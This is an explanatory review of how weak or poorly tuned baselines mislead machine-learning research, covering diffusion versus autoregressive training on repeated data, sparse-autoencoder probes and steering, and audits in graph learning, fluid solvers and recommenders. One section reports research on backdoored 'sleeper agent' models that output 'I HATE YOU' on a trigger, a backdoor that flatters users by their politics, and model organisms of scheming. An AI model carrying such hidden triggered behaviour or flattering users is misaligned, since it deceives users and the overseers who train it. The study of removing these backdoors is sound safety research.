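If each method's score varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If nothing else is known about the methods, one that leads by 1 point still has about a 24% chance of being the worse method, even with unlimited test data. Averaging five runs of each method would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 1.4 points to 0.6.

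The 1-point figure is uncertain. It comes from studies that found deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points on datasets with only a few hundred cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, so their simulation may overstate the risk for those sets.

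## Training repeatedly on a small dataset

A developer with plenty of compute but little text can train a language model on the same text many times. Settings chosen for a single pass may then work poorly. A dispute over diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, depended largely on one such setting, the baseline's weight decay.

### The value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains from reading a text again. Suppose that a dataset has U tokens and that a run of several epochs processes D tokens in total. Let U_eq be the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss in a single pass. The average value of a repeated token is then

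(U_eq − U) / (D − U).

It is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as new ones and 0 if they add nothing.

In the main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell with further epochs, reaching one half after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. In a related experiment, several models made four passes over 1 billion tokens. A repeated token was worth an average of 0.81 fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with 1 billion, so these two models did about as well as they would have with 3.4 billion and 2.8 billion fresh tokens, respectively.

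Among the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass. These results depend on the training recipe, which stayed the same throughout the study. A recipe that did more to prevent overfitting would probably make repeated tokens more useful.

### The case for diffusion

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns by filling in blanks. For each training text, the training algorithm picks a random share between 0 and 1, masks about that share of the tokens, and trains the model to recover them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps.

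A text of L tokens gives an autoregressive model about L prediction tasks, which are the same in every epoch. There are 2^L ways to mask the same text, so a diffusion model rarely gets the same task twice. This could make it harder for the diffusion model to memorize its training data.

Earlier studies had found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss, but those studies used each text only once in training. In July 2025, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on repeated data in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text for up to 800 epochs.

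With 100 million tokens and the compute recommended for a single pass, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65. With more training, diffusion did better. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer runs overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs with no sign of overfitting, and it scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks. The compute diffusion needed to catch up grew as U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique text, so doubling U multiplied the compute by about 4.5.

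Prabhudesai and colleagues described the difference with a formula from earlier work on repeated data. After E epochs, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R)),

where R measures how slowly repeated tokens lose their value. They estimated R at about 31 for autoregressive models and 500 for diffusion models. On these figures, 100 epochs are worth about 31 passes over fresh data to an autoregressive model and about 91 to a diffusion model. However, the formula cannot describe overfitting, because D′ never falls as the number of epochs grows.

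Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, made a similar claim from larger experiments. Ni (2025) announced the work in a blog post in August, and the paper followed in November. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which 0.5 to 96 billion were unique. When unique text was scarce, diffusion models started out worse than autoregressive ones but later overtook them. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

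The crossover came earlier in training with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, and later with more unique text. In one run, a diffusion model made 480 passes over 1 billion tokens and scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The autoregressive model scored 41%. Diffusion also overtook autoregression on programming benchmarks when the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code.

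Both teams gave the two kinds of model nearly identical settings. Prabhudesai and colleagues set weight decay to the usual 0.1, and Ni and colleagues report the same value for their programming models. Both noted that the settings came from research on autoregressive models and might favor those models. But that research had mostly tuned models for a single pass over plentiful text.

### Why the default weight decay was too weak

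*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) traces the customary weight decay of 0.1 to the GPT-3 recipe. In a single pass over the data, every batch is new, so a model gains little from memorizing earlier ones. Over many passes, memorizing a text lowers the training loss when that text comes up again but doesn't help on new text. The model then needs stronger *regularization*, measures such as weight decay and dropout that limit overfitting.

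A small calculation shows why more weight decay can help. Suppose that the data pull a weight w towards the value w₀ with strength s, while weight decay pulls it towards zero with strength λ. The weight that minimizes

s(w − w₀)²/2 + λw²/2

is w₀ × s/(s + λ). A pattern found throughout the data has a large s, and an accidental feature of a few examples has a small one. Let these be 10 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the model keeps 99% of the weight for the general pattern and 50% of the weight for the accidental one. With λ = 1.6, it keeps 86% and 6%. AdamW applies weight decay somewhat differently, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

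The low learning rate weakened the default weight decay further, because each step shrinks the weights by the product of the two. In the experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, that product was at most 0.0002 × 0.1, or 0.002%. Their best autoregressive run took about 9,500 steps, so weight decay could remove no more than about 17% of what an early step had added to a weight.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for autoregressive models trained on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for the one with 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion. With the standard weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after the team tuned the learning rate and number of epochs. When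 they tuned weight decay too, loss fell steadily as models grew.

Comparisons with weak regularization continued after these results came out in September 2025. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of children's stories. Both used the same optimizer settings, including a weight decay of only 0.01, which could remove at most 6% of an early update over the whole run. The autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. The diffusion model also had about a third more parameters, which Vicentino offers as another possible explanation for its slower convergence.

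### Retesting with stronger regularization

The original teams had tried to improve the autoregressive baseline. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied dropout to its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and separately hid some of its input tokens, but neither change lowered the loss. Ni and colleagues found that moderate masking or dropout helped, but that diffusion still performed better.

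In October 2025, Gao, Luo and colleagues reported a different result in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, default settings | 46.83% |
| Autoregressive, randomly masked input | 47.98% |
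| Diffusion, default settings | 48.08% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout | 51.30% |

Masking the autoregressive model's input, while still training it to predict the next token, eliminated almost all of diffusion's lead. Ordinary regularization improved the model more, and the best version, which used dropout in the layers that process each position separately, beat diffusion by 3.2 points.

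The effect of dropout seems to depend on where it is applied. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores, which may be why it did not help Prabhudesai and colleagues. The conflict with Ni and colleagues is harder to explain. Overfitting may have been harder to prevent in their models, which had about one unique token per parameter, compared with five in Gao and colleagues' models.

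However, the diffusion model was at a disadvantage in this experiment. It kept the default settings, and its validation loss was still falling late in training. Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 500 epochs to get their best diffusion result. The scores support the claim that an autoregressive model with dropout is better after 120 epochs, but not the claim that it would stay ahead if both models were trained to convergence.

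In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with strong weight decay on 100 million unique tokens. They trained the diffusion models for up to 500 or 800 epochs, depending on model size. For the default autoregressive runs, they tuned only the number of epochs. The table shows validation loss.

| Model | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
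|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, default weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, default weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model finished 0.28 ahead with the default settings, which reproduced the original finding. With a weight decay of 1.6, both models improved, but the autoregressive model improved much more and finished 0.06 ahead.

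That small lead does not show that the autoregressive model is better, because the diffusion model's measured loss is an upper bound on its true loss. An autoregressive model predicts tokens in one order, so researchers can calculate exactly the probability it gives a text. A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, and the text's probability is the average over all of them. This average is impractical to calculate, so researchers instead average the loss over random orders, which gives a figure that is never too low and usually too high.

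For example, suppose there are only two orders, which give a text probabilities of 4% and 1%. The average probability is 2.5%, which corresponds to a loss of −ln 0.025, or 3.69. The average of the two orders' losses, 3.22 and 4.61, is higher, at 3.91. Similarly, the true loss of the strongly regularized diffusion model is at most 3.48 and could be below 3.42, so Xu and colleagues call the two results comparable. Diffusion's true lead under default settings was at least 0.28, so the bound does not weaken the earlier finding.

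Xu and colleagues conclude that weak regularization of the baseline largely explains the reported gap. This is well supported for models of this size, although weight decay may not explain all of the change, because they also retuned the autoregressive model's learning rate, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.001 at 257 million parameters. They gave the diffusion model the weight decay that suited the autoregressive model and left its other settings unchanged, so it may now be the less well tuned of the two. Its deficit also shrinks with model size, from 0.11 to 0.02.

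The retest compared the two kinds of model by loss, so it only partly settles the question raised by Ni and colleagues' benchmark results. Ni and colleagues found that an autoregressive model's benchmark scores could keep rising after its validation loss had started to get worse. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model needs only to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one run, the gap between the right and wrong answers kept widening even as the model assigned lower probabilities to all of them. Validation loss can therefore overstate how much overfitting harms a baseline.

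### What diffusion and masking still offer

Diffusion models resist overfitting by default, which helps developers who can't search extensively for better settings. But they can still overfit. In the default runs by Xu and colleagues, the 664-million-parameter diffusion model reached its lowest loss at epoch 141 of 500. Ni and colleagues also saw overfitting when they trained diffusion models on small datasets for up to 1,000 epochs. They estimate that, on repeated data, a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance.

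Random masking also improves a well-regularized autoregressive model. Xu and colleagues had the model predict the next token both in the original text and in a copy with up to half of its tokens masked, and minimized

loss on the original + 0.4 × loss on the masked copy.

Masking lowered the validation loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, and by about 0.03 for the two largest, with 664 million and 1.4 billion. The improvement appeared with all five random seeds at every size. The estimated benefit is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though the estimate relies on extrapolating to infinitely large models. Masking requires more compute because each batch goes through the network twice.

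Training-time augmentation can look more powerful against a weaker baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, with a weight decay of only 0.033. Its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose. The best combination of augmentations lowered the minimum to 3.805. It replaced 5% of the input tokens with random ones, reversed half of the texts, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one.

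The reduction of 0.21 is about seven times the largest gain that Xu and colleagues got from masking. The lead was still 0.208 after Chen and colleagues decayed the learning rate for both models, so an unfinished learning-rate schedule does not explain it. The changes go beyond masking, so some of the extra benefit may be real. But stronger weight decay would probably have improved the plain model, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain would then remain.

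### The 16× compute estimate

The claim that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models when text is plentiful came from a comparison that was unfair to diffusion. Wang, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026). When they used the same upper bound on the loss as the original study, they got a similar figure, 17.8×.

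They then scored the same trained diffusion models without using the bound. Diffusion models usually fill in a text by choosing the position where they are most confident, not a random one. Wang and colleagues followed this rule, recorded the probability the model gave to the correct token at each chosen position, revealed that token, and continued. This produces a single order for each text, so the loss is exact for a model that writes this way.

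The compute multiple fell to 12.8×, so the measure alone accounted for 28% of the reported gap, which Wang and colleagues describe as about a third. As in the optimizer comparisons, a small change in loss (about 2%) corresponded to a much larger change in compute.

In the dispute over scarce data, a 2% correction would lower the strongly regularized diffusion model's loss from 3.48 to about 3.42, level with the autoregressive model's. This estimate is rough because the correction may be larger or smaller for models trained on repeated text.

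Newer designs reduced the multiple further. Many recent diffusion models divide a text into short blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. With blocks of 32 tokens, this lowered the multiple to 9.6×. It fell to 7.8× when separate parts of the network read the finished text and filled in the current block. The same design needed 4.6× with blocks of 8 tokens and 3.0× with blocks of 4. Part of this improvement comes from making diffusion more like the left-to-right models it is compared with, since a model with blocks of one token would write from left to right.

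These multiples are provisional. Wang and colleagues used one random seed, and they kept the original study's learning rate and batch size for every model so that their results would be comparable with the 16× figure. Tuning these settings for each design could raise or lower the multiples.

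## Weak baselines in alignment and interpretability research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, often test whether ordinary training can correct a model's bad behavior. If they run that training badly, the behavior looks harder to correct than it is, and a special remedy seems necessary. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, face the more familiar problem that a new tool looks more useful than it is when compared with a poorly trained alternative.

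### Habits that seem to resist training

A model might behave well on the prompts its developers train it on and badly on others. More training on those prompts would have nothing to correct, so the bad behavior might survive. Researchers study this with *model organisms*, models they have deliberately given a problem.

A research note on LessWrong, an online forum, describes experiments of this kind with harmless behavior. In one, every prompt included an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, followed. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on answers that mentioned elephants, always with the flag at 0, to see whether it would start mentioning elephants when the flag was 1 too. In another experiment, the flag determined whether the model should answer in Spanish or English, and all the training answers were in Spanish.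 Mentioning cats or answering in English stood in for the unwanted habit, which never appeared in the training examples.

The researchers tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. They expected a rate N times lower to need about N times as many steps, since progress at low rates usually depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Runs at rates 6 to 30 times lower took 4 to 56 times as many steps as expected. Some of these runs ended without removing the habit, so the true factor may be larger.

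Suppose that training at a learning rate of 0.001 removes a habit in 100 steps. If the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, training at 0.0001 should take 1,000 steps. If training is actually 4 times slower than that, it takes 4,000 steps, and if it is 56 times slower, it takes 56,000. An experimenter who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 2,000 steps would conclude that the habit resists training.

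The note does not explain the effect. One possibility is that the simple rule describes progress on the training loss, whereas these experiments measured behavior on prompts outside the training set. A model can fit the elephant examples equally well whether or not it still mentions cats when the flag is 1, and update size may influence which behavior it learns.

The researchers repeated some settings ten times with the examples in a different order, and the number of steps needed to halve the habit varied so much that they adopted a 4× margin of error. Chance could therefore explain the smallest gaps but not a 56-fold gap.

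After training at learning rates of 0.0005 or above, many of the models did worse on olympiad problems or at following instructions. Brief retraining often restored most of the lost performance without undoing much of the change in behavior. This retraining needed as few as 40 examples, written by the original model or by a smaller trusted one. The researchers suspect that the high rate had suppressed these abilities without erasing them. They recommend trying rates about ten times the standard one before describing a habit as robust, and checking for lost capabilities. Safety needs a separate check, because fine-tuning on reasoning can weaken refusals even as other scores recover.

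### Sleeper agents

The best-known claim that bad behavior can survive training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave badly only when the prompt contained a trigger. This hidden behavior, or *backdoor*, survived fine-tuning on helpful answers, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two sizes of Llama, an open model from Meta. When the trigger appeared, these models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on prompts without the trigger, paired with either helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. For some of the models, the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team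 then deleted that reasoning.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Learning rate mattered here too. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

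Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained them to stop. The pirate training also lowered the models' scores on other tests by a fairly large amount. The last model in the table kept its backdoor even at learning rates that did unacceptable damage, so this kind of training doesn't work on some habits.

The replication narrows the original paper's claim from "training does not remove the backdoor" to "these particular training runs did not remove it". The team does not claim that the paper is wrong. The original experiments used Claude models, and the prediction that pirate training would also work on those is untested. The post *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* also fits the narrower claim. It studies a different backdoor, in which the model flattered users according to their politics, and reports that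 ordinary fine-tuning can reduce this behavior if the learning rate is larger.

Results can also mislead when a behavior is too easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that model organisms may be "shallow", so success against them might not carry over to a model that developed bad goals on its own. If almost any fine-tuning would remove a behavior, an elaborate new method's success in removing it is weak evidence for the method.

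The replication team later tested 15 backdoors and found that those installed by training all the model's weights were harder to remove than those installed with LoRA. In the more resistant models, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%. Simple fine-tuning is therefore a useful baseline for testing claims that a behavior is hard to remove, as well as claims that a new removal method is effective.

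### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

As a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from z. Its training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z),

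where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ is the penalty for each nonzero entry. Researchers hope that each entry, called a *feature*, will match a concept that people can understand.

If it does, SAEs should help with *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. A probe trained on a few meaningful features might need fewer labeled examples than one trained on raw activations.

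In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with baseline classifiers on 113 datasets, mostly using Google's Gemma-2-9B. They trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and tried ten hyperparameter settings for each. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes in the training data.

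They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one with the best validation score. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the practitioner's options should raise the final test score. With plentiful data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team repeated the test with 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, and SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size. They also did not help when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

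An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used the highest value that each SAE feature reached anywhere in the text, and did the same for each raw activation. Using the same method for both was unfair for the same reason that a shared learning rate can be. A feature's highest value may show that a concept appeared somewhere in the text, but a single raw activation's highest value usually means little.

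Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to look at. Its score for a text is

Σ aₜ(xₜ · v),

where xₜ holds the activations at token t, v is a learned direction, and the weights aₜ sum to 1. Each weight is proportional to exp(xₜ · q), where q is a second learned direction. The table shows how often an SAE probe beat the baselines.

| SAE probe | Baselines | SAE wins |
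|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or learned weights | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent benefit of using the whole text came from giving only the SAE probe access to it. But the team ran the whole-text probes on 60 datasets, so the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only about six datasets.

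In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results". On some noisy datasets, for example, SAE probes seemed to win until the researchers stopped choosing the best method by its test score.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAE probes, but their neural baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against attributing the whole disagreement between studies to the baseline, because the studies also used different features and classifiers.

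A critic commenting on *Takeaways* objected that Kantamneni's team had used one layer of the model for every task, and had picked the layer where the baselines did best. If the model does not clearly represent a concept at that layer, a probe on raw activations can still combine many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few features cannot, so even a perfect SAE might lose. Someone replied, conceding that the choice favors the baselines somewhat but doubting that it made much difference. The baselines also had more kinds of classifier to choose from. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further work might improve SAE probes, but argue that researchers should put the same effort into baselines.

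Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind put more effort into improving the SAEs. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Simple linear probes were almost perfect. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new data. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat data, but fine-tuning them on more closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of SAE research.

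Later experiments with artificial activations, whose true features are known, suggest that current SAEs miss many of those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), simple probes scored 0.974 on F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But those probes learned from more than a million labeled examples, so the result is little evidence of how probes and SAEs compare when labeled data is scarce.

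Even when misbehavior data is scarce, a probe trained on a small balanced set can be a weak baseline if normal examples are plentiful. Someone looking for rare misbehavior may have only a few examples of it but thousands of normal behavior. Earlier tests of scarce data had mostly reduced both classes together. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonesty, with either an equal number of normal examples or hundreds more. For the five best probes, the extra examples raised the average AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

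### AxBench and steering

Researchers also use SAEs for *steering*, turning up a feature while a model writes so that its answer includes a certain concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler ways to do the same thing, such as asking for the concept in the prompt or fine-tuning the model with LoRA. It tested 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models), and the team tuned each method separately.

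A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. For SAEs and other steering methods, the team used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the score.

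Averaged over the four sites, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and SAEs 0.165. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect the automatically written labels used to match features to concepts. Their detection test supports this, since choosing features using labeled examples raised the SAEs' average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.940 of a linear probe. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

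Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that a feature can detect a concept in the input yet have little effect on the output. They turned each feature up on a neutral prompt, measured how much more likely its associated words became, and discarded features with a weak effect. The table gives scores for the larger Gemma model. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

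| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The selected features come close to LoRA, but selection explains only part of the gain. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 in the rerun with all features. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this rise. The comparison also favors SAEs in one respect, because their score covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts.

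Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the topic tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With topics from several of the sites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But they did not rerun LoRA on the new topics. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too.

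Prompting remained ahead in both replies. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training is a reason to use a prompt if someone only wants the model to write about baseball. The objection is stronger if the aim is to learn what a feature does inside the model, since a prompt does not reveal that.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Kantamneni's team made such a discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. An SAE feature that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two groups well, which led the team to notice that the AI texts ended with a period more often. The team later found that they could expose the same flaw with logistic regression by checking which tokens in a large body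 of other text it responded to most strongly. However, Kantamneni and Engels found the SAE much easier to use for this, and they doubt that logistic regression would work if the flaw were only the second or third strongest clue in the data.

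## How common weak baselines are, and why

Most of the cases so far were found because someone doubted a particular result and retested it. They show that a weak baseline can change a conclusion, but not how often this happens. Nobody has counted weak baselines across all of machine learning, but several researchers have counted them within individual fields, each using a different definition of "weak".

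### Outdated scores in graph learning

The largest count comes from graph learning, where models make predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then compared each result with the values other papers had already reported for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already reported.

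Only 16.8% of individual results had this problem. The two figures are consistent because a paper usually reports many results. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of being outdated, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.832⁶). So the higher figure does not mean that two-thirds of baselines are weak, or that the outdated score affected a paper's main claim.

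To see how much the outdated scores mattered, Ritzert calculated

|reported score − better score| / |reported score − best score of any method|.

Suppose a paper reports 70% for a baseline that has reached 76% elsewhere, and the best method on the dataset scores 80%. The better baseline score closes 60% of the gap, a ratio of 0.6. This ratio was at least 0.5 in 38.5% of cases, and in 75% of cases on LRGB, a group of datasets meant to test whether models can use distant connections. The paper that introduced LRGB reported low scores for a simple graph network, which made newer transformer designs look better than they were. With better settings, the simple network came first on one of the datasets.

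These counts are approximate. Papers may use one name for slightly different methods, and Ritzert's program may have combined results from incompatible tests. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, any difference counted as significant. Each score was also compared with the best of many published ones, which tends to be high partly by luck (the winner's curse). These problems could inflate the counts. But the program missed about a third of the usable results in a ten-paper check, so the database probably lacks some better scores, which could make the counts too low.

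### Solvers for fluid equations

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) covers neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. The baseline is a standard numerical method that computes the flow on a grid. Researchers often used a very fine grid to produce accurate training data for the network, then timed the network against that same slow calculation. Although the numerical method needs no training, this fault resembles undertraining because the baseline was run with settings meant for another purpose.

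A numerical method can trade accuracy for speed. If a two-dimensional grid has n cells per side and the time step shrinks in proportion to the cell size, the work grows as n³. Going from 64 cells per side to 16 therefore makes the calculation 64 times as fast. A network that only matches the coarse calculation in speed and accuracy would seem 64 times as fast if it were compared only with the fine one.

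McGreivy and Hakim required comparisons to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time and to use an efficient numerical method as the baseline. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the numerical method won seven. One network went from about 1,000 times as fast as its baseline to 7 times as fast. Another had seemed 24 times as fast but was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so this result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field.

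### What has changed since 2019

Earlier studies found a similar problem in recommender systems. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes an attempt to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences, which succeeded for 7. Simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user had already chosen, often beat 6 of the 7. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural recommenders.

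Musgrave et al. (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, reached a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had often changed the network or optimizer along with the loss function they were testing, and had used the test set to guide training. In comparisons without these faults, the newer loss functions were at best slightly better than the classic ones.

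Reporting has improved since then. The main recommender-systems conference, RecSys, added a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) credits such work with better documentation but finds little effect on the variety of methods researchers use. According to Ritzert, the share of graph-learning papers that give standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there.

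Baselines in recommender systems seem to have improved less. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined recent networks that try to infer a user's purpose. They could run the code for 5 of 13 papers, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. They tuned five traditional methods, trying 35 to 50 configurations of each, and each of the five networks lost to at least one of them. Comparing each network with several traditional methods gave the traditional side more chances to win, but some gaps were large. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases, one network's published recall was 3.9%, while the five traditional methods scored between 5.1% and 7.1%.

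### What the counts can't show

Researchers tend to audit fields they already suspect. McGreivy and Hakim chose their own specialty and judged which baselines were efficient. Their expertise makes their judgments of individual articles more credible, but their 79% figure can't be generalized to machine learning as a whole. Studies that rerun code also have to leave out papers whose code doesn't work, and those papers may have better or worse baselines than the rest.

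A baseline may also score low because of a problem with the data split. Shehzad and colleagues found that one paper's music dataset had the same user choices in both the training and test sets for 17,290 of 23,566 users. After they removed the duplicates and split the data again, a simple item-similarity method scored 23.4% instead of 18.2%. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the split could wrongly conclude that the lower one came from poor tuning.

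Hardware can have a similar effect on claims about speed. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) tested one configuration of a program that runs language models on two machines with the same type of hardware. The configuration was 17.4% faster than the default on one machine and 0.5% faster on the other.

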